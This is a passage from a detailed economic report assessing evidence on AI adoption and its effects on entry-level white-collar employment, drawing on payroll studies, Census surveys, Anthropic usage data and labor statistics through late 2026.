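Both can be right, because success on a whole job can lag far behind success on its parts. If a job consists of ten tasks that must all go right, an AI that succeeds at each task half the time completes the whole job about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per task it completes the job 11 percent of the time, at 90 percent it completes it 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it completes it 90 percent of the time. Steady progress on single tasks would therefore produce almost no finished jobs for years, then a rapid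 rise. This makes a score of 4 percent on whole projects in 2026 weak evidence about how AI will perform in 2029.

This example assumes that AI improves at all ten tasks together. If AI gets one of them right only 10 percent of the time, it can complete at most 10 percent of the jobs, however good it becomes at the other nine. The disagreement about capability depends largely on whether judgment improves along with the skills that computers can check. The evidence is mixed. Kwa and colleagues found that models were worse at messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on tidier ones, and the jump in Epoch's scores also suggests that judgment is improving. METR's staff, however, found nothing they could use in the tests that models designed for them a year and a half after Kwa and colleagues' paper.

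GDPval may resemble entry-level work more than senior work. A manager usually decides what a junior analyst should work on, supplies the files and checks the result, which is close to how GDPval works. The case that AI can soon do most of the work is therefore considerably stronger for the entry-level jobs Amodei named than for white-collar work in general. But employers also hire juniors to learn the business and become managers, and none of these tests measures how well AI could do that.

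## How quickly employers are putting AI to work

AI eliminates jobs only where employers use it, however capable it becomes. According to the Census Bureau, about a quarter of US businesses were using AI for any purpose in early October 2026. Other surveys give figures two or three times as high, and people on both sides tend to cite the figure that supports their view.

### Why the surveys disagree

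Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about use "in producing goods or services". According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, then jumped to about 18 percent when the Bureau began asking about any business function. A bakery that used AI only to write its advertisements could now answer yes. Under the new wording, use rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Later figures may not be comparable with these, because Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order has required the Bureau since October 19 to ask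 about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI.

These figures count a shop with three employees the same as a bank with 30,000. Large firms adopt sooner. By October, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, but only 21.1 percent of those with five to nine did. Suppose nine firms have five employees each, a tenth firm has 100, and only the largest uses AI. Then 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 69 percent of the workers are at a firm that uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

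Surveys of workers give even higher figures, partly because some people use chatbots at work even if their employer hasn't adopted AI. About 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Surveys of executives give the highest figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 percent said their firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

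| Who counts as a user | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| US firms using AI in any function | Winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| US firms using AI in any function | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |

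The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. This figure needs care because the data appear to come from Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software, whose customers are not a representative sample of all American businesses.

Eurostat found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. National rates ranged from about 42 percent in Denmark to 5 percent in Romania. Firms in both countries can buy mostly the same models, so availability explains little of the difference.

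AI's effect on jobs depends more on how firms use it than on whether they have it. In the Census working paper, 57 percent of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66 percent used it only to augment tasks. Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in their operations to accommodate it, were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. After the economists controlled for both factors, employees' use of AI in their own tasks was not significantly associated with staff cuts. The pattern is only a correlation, but it suggests that the number of chatbot subscriptions is a poor guide to future job losses.

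### What Claude users hand over

Amodei expects companies to move from augmentation to automation, and Anthropic tracks the balance between the two among its own customers. For its Economic Index, the company samples conversations with Claude, uses a model to match them to tasks in the O*NET database, and classifies how the person worked. A conversation counts as automation if the user gives an instruction and takes the result, or only sends back corrections. It counts as augmentation if the user develops the work with Claude, asks it to check something, or tries to learn.

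On the Claude website, augmentation made up 53 percent of conversations in February 2026, up from 52 percent the previous November, according to PPC Land. Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software delegate more. Anthropic classified 77 percent of this use as automation in September 2025, but that share had fallen sharply by February, according to its March report (Anthropic, 2026). Much coding had moved to this channel through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which breaks a job into many small requests that the classifier labels separately. The drop therefore does not establish that businesses were taking work back from AI.

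Anthropic's June report (2026) compared how people produce a blog post or article in different products. The median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt. Across all kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same work. A gap remained when both groups used the same model. Companies could therefore shift toward automation by changing products, without waiting for better AI, although people who choose a coding agent may already be more willing to delegate.

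About 49 percent of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. This figure counts every task that has ever turned up in the data, so relatively few accountants can add an accounting task to the list for the whole profession. The figure barely changed between November and February. On the website, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task.

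Anthropic sees only its own customers, who write far more software than the average worker. It cannot see whether anyone used the AI's output, let alone whether an employer then needed fewer people. Its survey of about 9,700 users is skewed the same way, since roughly 30 percent of them work in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of American workers. In a result that bears on junior jobs, people in their first year of work put the share of their tasks that AI could do about ten percentage points higher than people with at least 15 years' experience did.

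### Where the saved time went

Automation reduces employment only if employers use the time it saves to employ fewer people. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues report a randomized experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. Some received an AI tool inside the programs they already used for email, meetings and documents. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or type of tasks people did, so the saved time led neither to fewer staff nor to measurably more output. Perhaps this is to be expected when an employer gives a tool to scattered individuals without changing their jobs.

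Software developers did produce more with AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company in which some of 4,867 developers were randomly given an AI coding assistant. Completed tasks rose by about 26 percent, though the estimate is imprecise and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent. Less experienced developers gained the most.

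METR got the opposite result in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on code they knew well. Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterward they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. METR thinks AI probably does speed such developers up now. The original result is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

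All these trials tested tools much weaker than the agents of late 2026. The evidence on those agents is newer but not experimental. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools, and junior jobs made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. Human attention had become the limiting factor, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

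Other companies describe something similar. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the position was eliminated (summarized in Neely, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, 2026). One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an agent took over checking documents against its rules. Companies that buy Claude and agree to talk to Anthropic about it are not typical. Still, the interviews fit the Census correlation better than they fit the email experiment, since they show firms saving on staff when they rebuild a process around AI.

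### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organizations to take decades to rebuild their processes around AI. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) distinguishes between inventing better models, developing products that use them, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. A laboratory can release a new model every few months, but a hospital or an insurer can change its procedures, contracts and training only as fast as people can manage. The essay's main precedent for this slow adoption is electrification.

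Several obstacles slow this last stage. Where a mistake can kill or bankrupt someone, an employer that may be liable wants evidence that the system works in its own setting, and good test scores don't supply it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed most cases when outside researchers checked it. Licensing laws reserve much medical, legal and accounting work for qualified people. Old software is another very common obstacle, because an agent can't process claims if it can't reach the system that holds the records. Redesigning the work itself also takes time, and it held up AT&T for decades. The companies that Anthropic interviewed said their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces.

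This argument is convincing for hospitals but less so for the jobs Amodei had in mind. Consultants and software developers generally need no license. In law and accounting, licensing and liability mainly protect the partners who sign the work. Old software and slow reorganization do protect juniors, but only until firms replace the software and finish reorganizing.

Amodei's five-year limit allows for slow adopters, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he maintains that slow adoption will only delay job losses. He argues that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that where established companies lag, startups will either help them fit AI into their work or take their customers.

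The claim that people are adopting AI quickly is right if trying it counts as adopting it. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that 39 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, while the internet took two years from its commercial opening to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a chatbot costs almost nothing for someone who already owns a computer, whereas early personal computers were expensive. They add that most people use AI for a small part of their working time, which the executives' 1.5 hours a week supports.

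The argument about startups is harder to test. A new firm has no old software to replace and no employees to retrain, so it could run with few junior staff from the start. But it still has to win business, and clients choose auditors and law firms largely on reputation. In such fields, startups may speed up AI adoption mainly by frightening established firms into moving faster.

### Cheaper AI and bigger bills

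If cost were the main obstacle to employers using AI, that obstacle should be disappearing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. Answering doctoral-level science questions at 75 percent accuracy cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

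Yet in 2026 many companies were trying to limit their AI spending. Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Uber capped AI use at $1,500 per employee a month, and that the heaviest users among businesses were spending about $7,500. According to ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), a Bain consultant told the Associated Press that her clients' costs had been doubling "almost every other month". Kelly (2026) writes in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* that 89 percent of organizations in a survey by the software company Cloudera had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of costs.

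A company's AI bill can rise even as prices fall. If the price of a given result falls to a thirteenth of what it was and the company buys 20 times as much, its bill rises by about half. Agents increase usage because they work for hours and process far more text than a chat does. Companies also tend to buy the newest models, which cost about as much as the ones they replace.

That habit helps explain why Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a much slower decline. Zhu compared the list prices of models on sale with their capability. He estimated that the price per token, the small unit of text AI companies charge for, fell about 40 percent a year at constant capability between January 2025 and July 2026. He could not establish any decline for completed tasks, though his data were too sparse to test Roodman and Bye's estimate. If costs fell 13-fold a year, work that costs $7,500 a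 month now would cost under $600 next year. At Zhu's rate, with the same number of tokens, it would cost $4,500, which is close to a junior salary in many places. A company gets nearer the faster rate if it keeps moving routine work to the cheapest model that can do it.

The budget cuts seem aimed more at controlling spending than at abandoning AI. Uber's cap still allows $18,000 a year per person, more than a fifth of the cost of an employee on whom it spends $80,000. Cloudera's 89 percent includes companies that redesigned a plan, even if they end up using more AI. In the Census survey, AI use kept rising, from just over 21 percent of businesses in the second quarter, as reported by TechInformed, to 24.6 percent by October.

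### The pace the forecast requires

Amodei's forecast period ends in May 2030, counting from his original interview. The share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. If it keeps rising by the same amount each month, nearly all large employers should be using AI in some way by the deadline. But his forecast requires much more, because employers would also have to eliminate jobs.

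Suppose that by 2030, 80 percent of entry-level office jobs are at employers that have rebuilt this work around AI. Those employers would have to eliminate 63 percent of their entry-level office jobs for half of all these jobs to disappear. If their share is 60 percent, they would have to eliminate 83 percent. If it is below half, the forecast fails even if they eliminate all of them.

Census figures for the winter of 2025–26 give a rough starting point. They show that 18 percent of firms used AI, and about a third of those, or some 6 percent of all firms, did more than augment tasks with it. That share would have to double about every 17 months to reach 50 percent by May 2030, or about every 14 months to reach 80 percent. AI use of any kind has been growing more slowly, at a rate that would double it in about 21 months. This comparison understates Amodei's case a little because it counts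 firms rather than jobs, and large firms are ahead in using AI. But it also overstates his case, because a firm that does more than augment tasks may still be a long way from running a department without juniors. In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Anthropic's own economists see knowledge workers' job prospects suffering by 2030 only if the economy grows faster than it ever has. With growth of up to about twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range.

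Amodei's prediction could come true by its deadline without employers dismissing anyone. If people spend about three years in an entry-level job before they are promoted or leave, an employer that halves its entry-level hiring will have half as many juniors three years later. For the prediction to come true this way, employers across the economy would have to halve their entry-level hiring by about May 2027. If they waited until late 2028, they would have to stop it altogether.

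## What employment records show so far

If employers are using AI instead of hiring junior staff, the change should appear early in payroll records for people in their early twenties. The best-known study of such records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen well behind that of people the same age in other occupations. It found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread loss of jobs.

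### Young workers in exposed occupations

The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American companies that together have over 26 million employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only companies with records for every month since January 2021, so that a company joining or leaving ADP would not look like hiring or layoffs. This left 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) counted 250,000 to 350,000 of them aged 22 to 25. They divided the workers into six age groups and sorted occupations into fifths by the 2023 exposure scores for GPT-4. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners and home health aides, and the most exposed includes accountants, customer service representatives and software developers.

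From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers in the most exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end. If those jobs had grown as fast as the rest, there would have been about 110. The shortfall is 21 out of 110, or about 19 percent. About half of it is jobs that disappeared and the rest is growth that didn't happen, so it is wrong to describe the result as a 19 percent fall in employment.

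Over the same period, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10 percent. Experience seems to have protected workers in these occupations, at least until mid-2026.

Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young people left or lost exposed jobs fell after 2022, by at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one partial exception, a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

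The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. The economists compared occupations by their automation score, holding constant overall use of Claude and its use as a helper. For each standard deviation increase in that score (roughly the typical distance of an occupation from the average), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was under 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. Use of Claude as a helper had no clear link to young people's employment, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern.

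### Why people quote 13, 16 and 19 percent

The 13 percent figure comes from the original version of the paper, published in August 2025 with payroll data through July. The November 2025 version, with data through September, gave 16 percent. Both figures come from a comparison within companies, while the 19 percent figure comes from the simpler comparison described above. By that simpler measure, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later.

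Comparing workers within a company filters out troubles that affect the whole company. Suppose a software firm loses customers and cuts its junior programmers and junior cleaners by 10 percent each. Economists who compared its programmers with cleaners at a thriving hospital would wrongly link the cuts to AI exposure, but a comparison within the firm would show no difference between the two groups. If the firm had instead cut its programmers by 25 percent and its cleaners by 10 percent, the number of programmers would have fallen about 17 percent relative to the number of cleaners, and the comparison would count only that difference.

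These estimates have weakened since the original version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in many missing occupations. When they repeated the original test, which keeps only companies with many young workers, the estimate for the most exposed fifth was less than half its former size and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimate for the next fifth held up, at about 12 percent. With more companies included, the declines are about 7 percent for the most exposed fifth and 11 percent for the next, and both are statistically significant.

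The evidence within companies therefore still points to a decline, but no longer firmly supports one as large as 13 or 16 percent. The newer 19 percent figure is larger partly because it does not adjust for what was happening at each company.

### Other explanations for the decline

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI. Among companies with records back to 2018, employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes this gap, which also kept widening after rates stabilized and then fell. But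 the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software firms and banks.

Employers had also hired unusually many people for AI-exposed jobs during the pandemic, so part of the later decline could be a correction. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen about 30 points. By November 2022, the fall had erased the earlier 13-point gain. The economists argue that a correction should have ended there, but the decline continued for another 17 points.

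This is a good reason to doubt that over-hiring explains everything, but the timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. The 13-point drop before ChatGPT took about two and a half years and the 17-point drop after it took a little over three and a half, so the decline did not speed up. The decline was also under way by early 2023, and in September 2023 fewer than 4 percent of US businesses told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services. AI is very unlikely to have started the decline, though it may be why the decline has lasted so long.

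The study is weakest at ruling out education as an explanation. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which is not clearly different from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that AI is best at the formal, written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. They regard 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. They also found a divergence among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, and worse-prepared graduates cannot explain that divergence.

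Remote work might also hurt beginners, who learn less when their colleagues are at home. Lambert and Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), studied online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same test on ADP's records, the link with AI exposure became stronger and the link with remote work mostly vanished. Until someone explains why the two datasets give different results, neither result is conclusive.

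### How far the payroll sample represents the country

The ADP customers in the study are larger than typical American firms, and their employment grew about twice as fast as the national total. The sample also leaves out new companies, which may be hiring some of the young people that established companies are not.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the results from their ADP sample with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 13 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample, but only 2 points less in the survey. The survey's figure is also consistent with no gap.

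| Industries | Gap in ADP sample | Gap in national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |
| All industries | −13 points | −2 points |

The two sources closely match for the industries Amodei mostly had in mind. They differ for schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than others their age. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents accounts for some of this. If the rest is real, many young people who would once have become junior analysts at banks may have taken office jobs at hospitals instead, much as young women found other work when telephone exchanges became automatic. The survey cannot show whether this happened, because it does not follow individuals from one year to the next.

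In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used another national source, the monthly Current Population Survey, which is also the source of the unemployment rate. They found a modest decline in employment among 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed third of occupations. Like the Stanford economists, they found no rise in layoffs. But for young people entering the labor force, for instance from college, the chance of finding an exposed job straight away had dropped by more than 3 percentage points since late 2023. They saw nothing similar in past business cycles.

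### Danish firms with and without AI

All of this evidence compares occupations that AI could affect, so it doesn't show whether the employers hiring fewer young people are the ones using AI. Economists in Denmark could check this, because the Danish government keeps monthly records of every employee's earnings, hours and occupation and can link them to surveys.

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in eleven highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, lawyers and office clerks. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after chatbots appeared. If junior employment fell by 5 percent at both, for example, adopting AI would have made no difference.

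They found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged AI use did not cut young workers more than other workplaces did, even if they also bought chatbots and trained people to use them. Workers who used AI had the same earnings and hours as similar workers who did not, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. In RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the research, Humlum says the changes "have not yet surfaced in workers' paychecks".

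Work did change in other ways. Among chatbot users, 85 percent spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some moved to occupations where chatbots were more useful, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. They were too few to raise average earnings, and because they changed jobs by choice, their gains show little about how someone would fare after losing a job.

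Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that comparing AI adopters with other firms also has weaknesses. Adopters may have already been growing faster. Non-adopters may stop hiring juniors because they expect to use AI soon, or because a competitor with AI has taken their customers. The groups in Denmark also overlapped, since about 40 percent of workers whose employers offered no encouragement, tools or training had still used a chatbot for work.

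The Danish study is nonetheless the best evidence that something other than AI caused much of the decline up to 2024. Its data run late enough to address this, because the decline among young workers had already appeared in both countries by then. But they end before companies had the agents of 2026. The effects of chatbots that answer questions are a poor guide to what happens when a firm hands a whole process to AI, which is when the companies Anthropic interviewed began to reduce hiring.

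### Why pay has not fallen

In the Dallas Fed article *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis found that employment fell but wages rose in the tenth of US industries most exposed to AI. Employment in those industries fell by 1 percent after late 2022, while national employment grew by 2.5 percent. Their average weekly wages rose by 8.5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5 percent and wages rose by 16.7 percent. If AI were simply replacing workers, demand for their labor would drop, and one would expect wages to fall along with employment.

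Davis thinks AI is replacing beginners and making experienced workers more valuable. Beginners mainly offer what they learned from textbooks, which AI can reproduce, while experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down. He tested this on 205 occupations by comparing what experienced workers and beginners earn. Greater exposure to AI went with slower wage growth in occupations where experience brings no extra pay, and with slightly faster wage growth in those where it brings a lot, such as law.

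Average pay can also rise just because there are fewer juniors. Suppose a team has two juniors earning $60,000 each and eight experienced workers earning $120,000 each, for an average of $108,000. If one junior leaves and isn't replaced, the average rises about 5 percent, to $113,300, though nobody has had a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided this problem by following people who stayed at the same company. Their base pay, adjusted for prices, grew a little more slowly in exposed occupations, at all ages. For young people starting a new job, pay had no obvious relation to exposure. Neither result includes bonuses or shares, which are a large part of pay in finance and technology.

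Steady wages offer limited reassurance, because Amodei's forecast of high unemployment requires employers to reduce employment rather than pay. If AI is the reason employers are hiring fewer junior workers while leaving starting pay unchanged, this is already happening on a small scale.

### Exposed workers across the economy

The labor market as a whole shows little sign of disruption. In the ADP sample, total employment grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

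The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. It measures change as the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the earlier mix. If half of all workers were clerks and half were nurses, and the shares later became 40 and 60 percent, the change would be 10 percent. In its 2025 report, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, the lab found that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and that some of the change had begun before the release. This measure would reveal mass displacement of office workers but not a shift from young workers to older ones, because the mix stays the same when a firm employs a 40-year-old programmer instead of a 23-year-old.

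Anthropic published its own labor market study, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, in March 2026. According to Blockchain News, unemployment among workers in exposed occupations had stayed stable, but 22- to 25-year-olds had become less likely to find jobs in those occupations. Workers over 30 showed no such decline. In a July 2026 essay, McCrory again found that unemployment had not risen among exposed workers relative to others. Anthropic's economists and the Dallas Fed's both find an effect among people trying to enter exposed occupations, and their hiring measures don't depend on ADP's customers.

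The unemployment rate of exposed workers is a much better test for experienced staff than for beginners because, as Atkinson and Yamco point out, the national survey records unemployed people under their last occupation. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and has only ever worked as a waiter counts as an unemployed waiter if he is out of work, and as employed if he still waits tables. McCrory's result is therefore good evidence that AI had not pushed many established office workers into unemployment by mid-2026, but it could hardly have detected the problem that the payroll records suggest.

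### How little young workers move the national rate

Even a severe loss of entry-level jobs would barely change the national unemployment rate, because few workers are both young and in occupations exposed to AI. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 percent of the labor force, according to Atkinson and Yamco, so those aged 22 to 25 make up roughly 7 percent. Census surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put about 36 percent of workers that age in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Young workers in those occupations therefore hold about 2.6 percent of all jobs, or some 4.2 million of the 163 million Americans with jobs.

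The table shows how far unemployment would rise if that group shrank and everyone missing from it were unemployed and looking for work.

| Fall in young exposed employment | People | Rise in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (decline in the ADP sample) | 0.5 million | 0.3 points |
| 16% (estimate of November 2025) | 0.7 million | 0.4 points |
| 19% (shortfall in June 2026) | 0.8 million | 0.5 points |
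| 50% | 2.1 million | 1.2 points |
| 100% | 4.2 million | 2.5 points |

These figures are upper limits, since many of the people affected will have found other work or stayed in education. They also assume that the whole country resembles ADP's customers, and national surveys suggest it doesn't. Atkinson and Yamco use the smaller decline in the Current Population Survey to calculate that job losses among young workers in exposed occupations could have added at most 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate by September 2025.

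Young graduates could therefore suffer a serious setback while unemployment stays at 4 percent. But even if all these jobs vanished and nobody who would have held one found other work, unemployment would rise only to about 6.5 percent. It would reach 10 percent only if AI displaced older office workers too, and so far employment of those workers in occupations exposed to AI has grown.

### Falling unemployment in a shrinking labor force

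U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, even as unemployment fell to 4.0 percent. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, and revisions removed another 78,000 from the September and October totals, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026).

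The unemployment rate may have fallen in November only because the labor force shrank by 178,000 people. If all of them had been unemployed and had stopped looking for work, that alone would explain the full drop of a tenth of a percentage point. If they had all retired from jobs instead, the rate would hardly have moved. The job and unemployment figures also come from separate surveys, one of employers and one of households, which often disagree in a single month. The margin of error for monthly job growth is over 100,000, so a loss of 6,000 is effectively no change.

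The labor force lost 1 million people over the year, some of whom may be graduates who gave up on office work and returned to college. But immigration has nearly stopped, a large generation is retiring, and people leave the labor force because of illness or to look after relatives. The government's yearly updates to its population estimates can also change the total without anyone having left a job.

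Economists disagree about what the report shows. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called it "awesomely strong" and argued that employers cannot add many jobs because nearly everyone who wants one already has one. But a shortage of workers would normally push wages up, and wages rose more slowly than prices over the year, which fits weak demand for labor better. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation, which would discourage hiring even without AI.

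The industries that lost jobs also give little reason to blame AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transportation and warehousing lost 13,000, but many workers in these industries, such as hotel cleaners and freight handlers, are among the least exposed to AI. Health care added 17,000 jobs. A decline caused by AI should be concentrated in finance, law, consulting and software, and among workers new to those fields.

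Unemployment would still be below the level Amodei predicts if the people missing from the shrinking labor force were counted as unemployed. J News Network reports 6.9 million unemployed people. If the million people missing from the labor force had stayed and were looking for work, there would be 7.9 million, and the rate would be about 4.6 percent. That estimate is slightly too low if the labor force would otherwise have grown, but adding another million would only bring the rate to about 5.1 percent.

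### What the records rule out and what they would miss

By the end of 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment or a mass exit from the labor force. Payroll records are also strong evidence that companies were not yet replacing experienced office workers in large numbers. These findings contradict claims that such losses have already happened, but they do not refute Amodei's forecast, which still has years to run.

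Smaller effects are much harder to detect in these records. In a typical month, the Current Population Survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. When the expected number is 36, chance alone will typically move the count by about 6, or 17 percent. A true decline of 16 percent could go unnoticed from one month to the next, and economists need a year or more of data, or private payroll records, to see it. Even a larger sample would not show whether AI caused the decline. To separate the effect of AI from those of education, remote work and the end of the pandemic boom, researchers need to know which employers use AI and for what. ADP removes its customers' names, so the Stanford economists could not match companies to their use of AI. They compared states instead and found the steepest declines for young workers in AI-exposed jobs where people use Claude the most, but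 those states may differ in many other ways.

The records also arrive too late to show much about the newest AI systems. The payroll data end in June 2026 and the Danish data in December 2024. An employer who decided this autumn to give junior work to AI agents might not cut graduate hiring until next summer, and researchers would find out some months after that.

The shortfall among young workers in AI-exposed jobs grew from 15 to 19 percent in the eleven months to June 2026. At that rate it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, Amodei's deadline. Actual employment in the group fell by 11 percent in three and a half years, and at that rate would be about 22 percent below its November 2022 level by the same date. People aged 22 to 25 are only a rough stand-in for entry-level staff, but on either measure the decline would be well under half, even if AI were responsible for all of it. The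 decline would have to speed up to match the forecast, but in the year to June 2026 the shortfall grew no faster than before, even though AI systems improved greatly.

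## What employers and AI executives say about job cuts

Payroll records show that employers employ fewer young people in some kinds of office work, but not why. Employers know their own reasons, and they can describe plans that will not appear in the records for another year or more. AI executives see new models before anyone else. But both groups choose what to say in public, where investors, customers, staff and regulators are listening.

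### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the employer's stated reason. It does not check whether the reason is true or whether the cuts go ahead. The AI figures below come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), and the totals come from the firm's own *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026).

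| Announced cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
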